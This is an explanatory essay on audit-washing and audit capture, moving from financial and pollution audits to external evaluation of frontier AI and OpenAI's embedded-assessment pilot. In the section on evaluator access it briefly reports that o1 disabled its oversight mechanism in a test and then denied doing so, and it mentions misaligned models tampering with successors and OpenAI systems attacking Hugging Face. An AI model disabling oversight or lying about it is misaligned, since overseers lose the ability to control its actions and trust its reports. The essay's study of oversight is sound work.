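# Audit-washing and audit capture: the case against third-party AI auditing

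## What is audit-washing, and how can an audit help the company it examines?

In an AI audit, an auditor assesses an AI system, or the company behind it, against a set of criteria and reports the results to the company, a regulator or the public. Such audits are in demand because outsiders cannot check most of what an AI developer says about its products. The training data, the internal test results and often the model itself stay inside the company. An auditor with access to some of that material can, at least in principle, check those claims on everyone else's behalf.

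Governments have begun to ask for audits, and developers are promising them. In early December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Critics worry that such promises may lead to audit-washing, in which a developer gains credibility from an outside audit but carries on as before.

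### Who audits, and against what

Audits are usually classified by who carries them out. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field by Sasha Costanza-Chock and co-authors, distinguishes three kinds. In a first-party audit, a company's own staff examine its system. In a second-party audit, a contractor hired by the company does. In a third-party audit, the auditors have no contract with the company and no obligations to it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, treats the three as points on a scale of independence.

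Auditors who are more independent of a company often have less access to its systems. Internal teams see the most and can stop a product before release. Amazon, for example, abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. But companies seldom publish what such teams find or say whether anyone followed their advice. ProPublica, a news organisation with no tie to the vendor, examined a US system that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending and showed publicly that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

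Companies also stretch the term "third-party". For example, pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, marketed a study of its product as a third-party audit, although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Members of the research community objected in an open letter. Even so, developers pay for many of the audits that are called third-party.

The standard the auditor uses matters just as much. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, and Julia Tréhu of the German Marshall Fund, a US think-tank, distinguish audits from assessments in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, which the Fund published in 2022. An audit in the strict sense compares a company's conduct with an external standard, such as an accounting rule or a law against discrimination, while an assessment compares it with the company's own goals and is therefore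 a weaker form of review. If a company's privacy programme promises yearly training for all staff, for example, an assessor could accurately report that the training took place without ever examining whether the company had any right to collect its users' data.

Writing on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, also uses the term "evaluation." *Audit Cards* (2025) reserves it for the test procedure underlying an audit, such as a benchmark or a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The paper argues that an audit works only if those tests are rigorous and their results inform decisions. A scientifically sound test can therefore fail as oversight if nobody has to act on the result.

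### Audit-washing and audit capture

Audit-washing means using a weak, narrow or inconsequential audit to claim that a system or company is safe, fair or lawful. Audit capture occurs when auditors come to serve the interests of those they audit because of money, access, career prospects or a shared outlook. Capture can produce audit-washing, since a company can use a lenient report to support a misleading claim, but either can occur without the other.

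HireVue, another seller of hiring software, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results, and the company released the report only to people who signed a non-disclosure agreement. Some critics also questioned the auditor's independence, but the misrepresentation complaint would hold even if ORCAA's work had been faultless. Conversely, a captured auditor might be lenient with a client that never mentions the audit to anyone, which would be bad auditing but wouldn't mislead the public.

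Capture can also happen without anyone lying. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes frontier companies as largely controlling what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public learns. An evaluator working on those terms could be scrupulous and still report only on the questions the company was willing to have answered.

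Developers are fairly open about what they hope to gain from outside examination. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists validating safety claims and guarding against blind spots, and adds that the company aims to "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, presents such assessments as a way to confirm developers' claims or build confidence in them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason, which is that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors if published. The company instead shows it to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

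None of this is improper, because a developer that has done careful work but cannot publish the details needs somebody credible to vouch for it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that independent verification could also make insurance against catastrophic AI risk possible, because insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for judging that risk. But people who read the announcement usually cannot tell a thorough audit from a perfunctory one. If both earn the company the same credit, it has an incentive to choose the perfunctory audit, which costs less and turns up fewer problems to fix.

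Some critics think evaluations benefit companies in more than reputation. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post by a campaigner at the advocacy group ControlAI, argues that they move the burden of proof away from AI companies. The campaigner thinks a developer should have to show that its model is safe, but that a culture of outside testing leaves evaluators to show that it is dangerous. One commenter on the post replied that working evaluation organisations make binding law easier to pass, because legislators then only need to make a voluntary arrangement compulsory. That is a reasonable answer, but it depends on the law being passed. Until then, the arrangement stays voluntary, and companies and their evaluators decide who bears the burden of proof.

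Some groups that want outside assessment to succeed also share this worry. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly built system of third-party assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### Goodman and Tréhu's argument

Goodman and Tréhu call the central harm false assurance. They argue that a poor audit is at best meaningless, and at worst draws attention away from the harms it claims to reduce or provides an excuse for them. They compare audit-washing with greenwashing, in which a firm earns a reputation for sustainability through cosmetic steps. The comparison holds because the public cannot inspect what lies behind either claim. An audit gives a company with something to hide a further advantage, because the reassurance appears to come from someone else.

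Goodman and Tréhu trace audit-washing to a lack of agreement on what an algorithmic audit is. Laws and policies used the word both for self-assessments and for rigorous reviews by independent bodies with access to the data. Goodman and Tréhu therefore ask four questions about any audit: who conducts it, what it covers, why it is done and how the auditors carry it out.

"Who" covers the auditor's qualifications, independence and access to data. It also covers contracts, because a non-disclosure agreement can stop anyone from comparing results across companies. "What" covers the audit's scope. An auditor who reads only the code will miss the choices people made around it, such as what management wanted the system to optimise and when staff may override it. Scope also includes when the system is audited, since it can pass in the laboratory and fail in use.

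Asking why an audit is being done distinguishes a check for compliance with a law from a test of whether a product works as its maker says. It also raises the question of what happens to a company that falls short. The answer can reveal drawbacks that enthusiasts for auditing overlook. Firms may see no reason to do more than the auditors' standard requires, and auditing a dubious tool, such as software based on pseudo-scientific ideas about job candidates, may make it look legitimate.

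The question of how an audit is done covers both methods and standards. They used the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo yearly external audits, as a cautionary example. As they read the law in 2022, it left the audit method open, and the consultancy Deloitte expected firms and their chosen auditors to work one out. Auditors mainly had to verify that a platform had assessed its risks and that its countermeasures fitted its own findings. They did not have to evaluate those risks independently. This comes close to turning the legally required audit back into an assessment.

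A good answer to one of the four questions can partly make up for a bad answer to another. A bill in Washington, DC would have had businesses audit their own algorithms for discrimination, which is normally the least trustworthy arrangement. Goodman and Tréhu thought it might be enough there because civil rights law already sets a clear standard and the companies would have to report to the attorney general. The Netherlands Court of Audit offers a stronger example. It published its framework for auditing government algorithms, applied it to nine of them, and found that six fell short. That result makes the audit hard to dismiss as mere show, though it was done within government, and private companies might give auditors less access.

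Goodman and Tréhu welcome the growth of auditing and think it could change technology in this century much as financial audits changed business in the last. But they object to relying on it before the standards exist. In the abstract of an earlier version, *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022), they called it "fanciful at this stage" to expect algorithmic audits to function like established financial ones.

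### Google's assessment and Facebook's audit

The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, often requires companies that settle privacy cases with it to obtain an outside assessment of their privacy programmes. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle pointed out that, over the same period, Google had lost several court rulings about its services, some of which suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

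The two results are compatible because the courts considered whether Google's services were lawful, while the assessment, on Goodman and Tréhu's account of how such reviews work, measured whether the company was meeting its own goals. A reader could have mistaken a finding of full compliance for evidence of lawful conduct, and nothing in the finding would have corrected the mistake. One company's report cannot establish how common this is, but Hoofnagle concluded more broadly, from a 2016 study of the Commission's privacy assessments, that success in them bears little relation to good privacy practice.

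Facebook's civil rights audit went wrong in a different way. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, the company commissioned it in 2018 from Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official, and Megan Cacace, a partner at the law firm Relman Colfax. Goodman and Tréhu class the audit as second-party because Facebook hired the auditors, but say that the auditors showed the necessary independence. The final report, published in July 2020, supports this. In its 89 pages, Murphy and Cacace criticised Facebook's handling of hate speech, election misinformation and white-nationalist content. They described its decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump as a significant setback for civil rights, and its general approach as "too reactive and piecemeal".

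Nothing obliged Facebook to act on the auditors' recommendations. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of them but said the company would not make every change the auditors called for. Rashad Robinson, president of the campaign group Color of Change, compared the recommendations to a road map without a vehicle. The audit also covered only the United States, at a time when Facebook's record abroad was under heavy criticism. In 2021, disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen revived complaints about the same shortcomings.

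The Facebook audit is not a clear-cut example of audit-washing. The harsh report brought Facebook bad headlines, and the company could hardly present it as proof that it was doing well. At most, it could claim credit for submitting to the audit. The audit also had some effect. Facebook created a senior post for civil rights, and Murphy wrote in 2021 of important and tangible outcomes that later crises had overshadowed. But the case shows that an honest and competent auditor is not enough. Because there was no benchmark for failure and no penalty for it, Facebook decided for itself how much the audit would matter.

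### Three routes to a misleading audit

These cases and the disputes over hiring software suggest three ways an audit can reassure people more than it should.

One is vague or self-chosen standards, as in Google's privacy assessment. The problem persists in frontier AI. Many developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks are an obvious standard for an auditor to use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve and found many of the commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. Certifying that a company complies with such a framework therefore provides little assurance.

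Audit-washing can also occur when an auditor depends on the company it examines. The pymetrics and HireVue disputes were partly about who had paid whom, although neither proves that money altered a finding. Financial and environmental auditing offer much better evidence than AI auditing on whether auditors go easier on clients who pay them.

The last way an audit can become audit-washing is for its findings to have no consequences, as at Facebook. This can happen even when the standard is sound and the auditor is independent.

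### Do developers act on what evaluators find?

Of the three, findings without consequences are the easiest to look for from outside, because both the finding and the response can leave a public trace. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for those traces in their paper *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026.

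They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They kept the 211 findings that were adverse and empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to what might be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own public frameworks. The last condition is sensible because it makes it harder for the industry to reply that the evaluators were worrying about risks no developer recognises. But the frameworks are somewhat vague, so applying it must have involved judgement.

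Of the 211 findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the authors had defined beforehand. The authors then checked whether the company had responded to these findings, by a demanding standard. A response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. It also had to be proportionate to the finding, and the company had to have documented it publicly with explicit attribution. Of the 179 findings, 25 had such a response and 154 (86%) did not.

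The Belfer Center study also found little response from policymakers. It documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, about 19%, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is a count of missing public records, and a company may fix a problem without leaving one. A developer may repair a weakness quietly because describing it could help people who are looking for the next one; Anthropic cites malicious use and commercial sensitivity as its reasons for withholding some safety information. A developer may also announce a new safeguard without crediting the outside team whose report prompted it, which the study counts as no response. It may fix a fault that testers found before release, so that the published report describes a problem already gone, or it may retire the model. Some of the findings may also have been mistaken. All of this would put the true rate of action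 above 14%, though these data don't show how far above.

Other considerations point the opposite way. A documented mitigation may not work, and the study could count only findings that became public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers evaluators who work temporarily inside a developer, points out that an exit clause in their agreement can let the developer keep adverse findings private, so that the public learns only that a review took place. The 1,120 would not include findings suppressed this way.

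The paper concludes only that there is limited public evidence that frontier developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. This still strongly supports the critics' argument, because the credibility an audit confers is public. If people are to trust a developer more because outsiders have examined it, they need some way of knowing that the examination made a difference, and they can't learn that from repairs they can't see.

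The study is less direct evidence of audit-washing. Its 449 reports include academic and government work, some of which developers presumably neither commissioned nor advertised. A company that ignores an unwelcome university paper may be negligent, but it has not used the paper to reassure anyone. To show audit-washing on any scale, a researcher would have to find cases where developers publicly cited an evaluation as grounds for confidence but left its findings unanswered.

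## Do auditors report less honestly when the client chooses and pays them?

Large companies generally choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. Researchers have studied this client-pays model for decades, and many of them start from the definition of audit quality in DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981). Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, defined it as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. This amounts to multiplying two probabilities:

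audit quality = chance of finding a problem × chance of reporting a problem once found

In an invented example, 100 companies each have a serious error in their accounts, and their auditor finds 80 of the errors and reports 90% of those, exposing 72. If the auditor becomes reluctant to upset its clients and reports only half of the errors it finds, it will expose 40, even though its staff are just as skilled. Better training cannot make up the difference, because an auditor that found all 100 errors but reported only half would expose 50.

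Auditors may be less likely to report problems when the client chooses and pays them, because the client can replace an auditor that reports too much. Outsiders would struggle to notice this. They can look up an auditor's qualifications and methods, but they learn that it kept quiet about a problem only if the problem comes out some other way.

DeAngelo also argued that large firms have more reason to be honest, because a firm caught covering up for one client may lose the rest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each client is worth $1 million to its auditor, and that a cover-up has a one-in-20 chance of being exposed and driving every other client away. An auditor with ten other clients faces an expected loss of $500,000, which is less than the $1 million it keeps by covering up. An auditor with 200 others faces an expected loss of $10 million, so covering up would be foolish. Much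 of the research over the next two decades linked larger firms with more accurate reports. But this reasoning depends on cover-ups having a fair chance of exposure, and on everyone in the firm acting in the firm's interests.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest audit firms and had many clients to lose. In 2000, one of them, the energy company Enron, paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. It had used billions of dollars of off-the-books activity to make its finances look better than they were.

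The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), criticised Enron's directors for letting Andersen do internal auditing and consulting while it was also the outside auditor. It also described briefings where Andersen told directors about high-risk accounting. Andersen had therefore noticed at least some of the danger but kept giving Enron's published accounts a clean opinion, so in DeAngelo's terms, much of the failure was in reporting.

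Andersen suffered the loss of reputation that DeAngelo's argument predicts. Clients left, a jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and it gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. But the risk of such a loss had not kept Andersen honest. One likely reason is that Enron's fees were a small part of the firm's worldwide revenue but mattered a lot to the Houston office that earned them. A partner whose career depends on one client may accept a small risk to the whole firm to keep that client.

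Critics of Andersen focused on its consulting fees from Enron. The case doesn't show how much those fees mattered, because without them Andersen would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to protect.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The U.S. Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act barred audit firms from selling many non-audit services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and internal auditing. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors. The Board can withdraw a firm's registration, and the Act let it impose fines of up to $15 million for each intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent violation. The Board answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve its rules and can reduce or cancel its penalties.

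The Act also took the choice of auditor away from managers. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2021), an industry body, a committee of directors independent of management must now appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. This puts some distance between auditors and the executives whose figures they check, but the committee is part of the client, so the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

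### Have the largest firms improved?

Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. One rough measure of audit quality at these and smaller firms is how often companies restate their accounts, meaning that they correct figures they have already published. US restatements peaked in the mid-2000s and have since fallen to well under half that level, apart from a jump in 2021, when SEC staff questioned how shell companies had accounted for certain securities. Companies may be making fewer errors, or auditors may be letting more of them pass, since an unreported error leads to no restatement.

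The PCAOB's inspections offer a more direct measure. Each year its staff review a sample of audits, chosen largely by risk, and publish the share in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest figures, which the Board released in August 2026.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
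|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Big Four together** | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculates that chance alone would produce the Big Four's improvement between 2024 and 2025 about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members and cut its budget. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the author suspects that results improved because a friendlier Board accepted some of these challenges.

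The author admits that this is speculation, and some of the other results don't fit it well. Inspectors still faulted a third of the audits they reviewed at BDO and Grant Thornton. They also faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The Board was evidently still finding problems, though it could have gone easier on only the largest firms.

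Even a real fall to 8% would be weak evidence about whether auditors report honestly on clients who pay them. The inspectors check whether an auditor did enough work to justify its opinion, which mainly affects the chance of finding a problem. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) also cautions that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. To measure honesty, a researcher would need to compare what the auditor reported with the truth about each client.

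### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues (2013) made that comparison for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how industrial plants got their auditors. At the time, they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. They did not count the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as one. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress left that out of the Act.

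Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor to visit three times a year, measure emissions and send a report to the regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

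The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The economists randomly placed 233 of them in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. They made four changes for the treatment group:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
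- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, engineers from the same colleges also rechecked a sample of plants in the control group, where the old system still applied. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

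The changes reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at treatment plants than at control plants, so the result does not depend on better auditors having joined the scheme. These firms could evidently measure pollution and report it accurately, and they did so more often when the plant was no longer their customer. Some misreporting remained, as treatment-group auditors still placed 39% of plants in the narrow band for airborne particles, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

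Plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance. Duflo and her co-authors attribute this pattern to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, which gave those plants the most to fear from an honest report. The 0.21 estimate is also partly due to a few very dirty control plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had evidence that the extreme readings were real.

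This experiment is the strongest evidence available that auditors shade their reports for clients who choose and pay them, and that they can stop. But the economists tested several changes together, so the effect of paying auditors from a central pool is unknown on its own. Auditors in the treatment group also earned nearly twice the usual fee and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Duflo and colleagues doubt that central payment would achieve much alone, because plants that could still pick their auditor would keep looking for a lenient one. They have some evidence that accuracy pay and rechecks helped, though it comes from comparisons that weren't randomised. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at control plants, perhaps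 because they realised that rechecks could happen there too.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The yearly audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act are the closest large-scale test of the client-pays model on algorithms. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU hire their own auditors. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the legal scholars Terzis, Veale and Gaumann predicted trouble before the first reports appeared, and asked whether PwC or EY would think carefully before publishing a negative report on the recommendation algorithms of Meta or Google. The detailed rules forbid fees that depend on the result and treat related consulting work as a conflict of interest. But a late addition states that firms that audit a platform's accounts should remain eligible to audit its compliance with the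 Act.

Like Goodman and Tréhu, Terzis and colleagues worried that platforms and their auditors would set the audit standard between themselves. Each platform proposes the benchmarks for its own audit, and an auditor who wants better ones can still pass the platform "with comments". Platforms could also pick auditors whose benchmarks are easy to meet. Specialists whom an audit firm brings in to examine algorithms would depend on that firm for future work, so they might soften their findings or have them suppressed by the firm. The Act also lets auditors leave out anything they could not audit if they explain why. Terzis and colleagues expected auditors to use this exemption to avoid the hardest questions about a platform's effects on society.

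The first 19 reports, published in late 2024, supported much of this. EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote 17 of them. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. EY judged Facebook against the text of the law and, where management had defined a vague term, against that definition. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance about how the platforms' algorithms were designed and run. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all 19 reports and found significant problems in how auditors checked the platforms' transparency practices.

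X, formerly Twitter, had hired a different firm, FTI Consulting. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that FTI was the only auditor in the first round to conclude that its client had broken the Act's duties to assess and reduce the risks platforms pose to society. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties and replaced it with BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold judgement wherever the European Commission is already investigating. The Commission was investigating X, and BDO followed that advice. Albert asks whether the audit system has already been captured.

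That is one platform, and a company may change auditors for innocent reasons. Some EU rules for other kinds of audit require it. Auditors also do reach negative conclusions about their clients. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article from KPMG, which sells these audits, every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. In the second round, 19 of 21 platforms received negative opinions, but the share of individual obligations with a negative conclusion fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG presents this fall as progress by the platforms. It could also reflect softer auditing, and nobody has repeated the auditors' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, to find out which.

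### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat result probably carries over to AI in one respect. Auditors there misreported to keep their customers, and an AI developer that picks its own auditor can also reward leniency with repeat business. The deterrent DeAngelo described may also be weaker in AI, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a specialist auditor has few other clients to lose if it is caught misreporting.

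AI auditing also has no settled equivalent of accounting standards. Gujarat's auditors worked with numerical limits, and a second team with the same instruments could show that a report was false. Accountants have detailed rules, even if applying them takes judgement. An AI auditor often has to decide what counts as a problem before looking for one, as the platform auditors did when they adopted management's definitions. A client can therefore influence the result before there are any findings, by steering the auditor towards a standard that its system already meets. This leniency is also harder to expose, because a second team that reaches a different answer may have used a different standard.

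The other big difference is liability. A US auditor of public companies can face lawsuits from investors as well as penalties from the PCAOB. Auditors of AI systems mostly have no comparable overseer, and courts haven't yet established what they owe to people who rely on their reports. Greater liability would give AI auditors more reason to be honest, but it can also make auditors say less. Albert thinks fear of legal trouble helps explain why platform auditors withheld their opinions wherever the Commission was investigating, where an independent opinion would have been most useful.

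## How far do evaluators of frontier AI depend on its developers?

Even evaluators who take no money from an AI developer need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, its training data or its behaviour in internal use. The developer can attach conditions to that permission and refuse it next time, which gives it some of the power that a client has over a paid auditor.

### How control of access affects an evaluation

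The developer chooses which model the evaluator sees, and when. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. A misaligned model could do serious harm during that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and evaluators cannot judge those procedures by testing the model alone.

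The developer also decides what information evaluators get with the model. OpenAI's system card for o1, a model from 2024, describes a test by Apollo in which o1 disabled its oversight mechanism and then denied it. Apollo had no access to o1's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, so it relied on asking o1 to summarise that reasoning. OpenAI cautioned that the summaries might not be faithful.

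Limits on evaluators' time and on their access to models and information lower the chance of finding a problem, which is the first half of DeAngelo's formula for audit quality. Limits on publication lower the chance of reporting it, which is the second half. Suppose a model has ten serious faults, five of which appear only when the company's own staff use it. An evaluator who sees nothing of that internal use can find at most the other five. If two of those appear only in an unreleased version, and the agreement forbids publishing anything about unreleased versions, the public will hear of at most three. At least seven faults would stay hidden even if everyone involved were honest and unpaid.

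The hope of being invited back can reduce both chances, because an evaluator may soften a finding or avoid pressing for a document that the company seems reluctant to hand over. No experiment like the one in Gujarat has measured how often this happens in AI, so the best available evidence is the terms under which evaluators work.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Those terms became a public issue in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company as embedded assessors with an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

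Ten days later, OpenAI published the areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and the principles it wanted them to follow. The principles included giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI also said that outsiders could assess models during training, but it had not named a partner or set terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

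OpenAI named the partners on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and the nonprofits METR and Transluce evaluate AI models, while Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. The table summarises the plans as OpenAI and Transluce described them. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for good results, and reward hacking is earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

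| Assessor | What it will examine | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to help monitor and debug training | Model internals, which it studies with its own software |
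| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions in unusual detail. Transluce and its staff accept no payment, though OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them on security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides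 whether to grant it.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If those steps fail, it can also approach the committee directly. This is better than leaving the decision to the team under examination, but the final appeal still goes to a body within OpenAI's structure.

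Some of this access is far better than what Apollo had for o1. Transluce's staff can read models' raw chains of thought, including those of at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is examining. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work is closer to a second-party audit than the other assessments are, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

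### Does OpenAI have a veto over the findings?

Under the terms that Apollo published, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce likewise keeps editorial control of its report, while OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Brief accounts of the programme can make OpenAI's control over publication sound complete. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), for example, OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's final report.

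OpenAI therefore has no general veto, but in two areas it can keep findings from the public whatever the assessors think. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because harm inside the company before release was one of Apollo's main reasons for wanting embedded assessors. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so somebody with authority over OpenAI should learn of any problem even if the public does not.

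Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Such a rule is defensible because an employee may be mistaken or only partly informed. But it weakens one of the main advantages of working inside a company, the chance to hear from staff about problems nobody has written down.

In return, assessors have the right to describe the limits on their work. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Transluce will publish a record of the access it asked for and what OpenAI granted or declined. These disclosures should make it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow assessment as a thorough one, at least to people who read the whole report, but they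 do not help anyone find the problems that the limits concealed.

### The dispute over employee-like access

None of these terms gives evaluators the access an employee has. Transluce states that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. As NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would presumably make employees with bad news about the company hesitate to get in touch.

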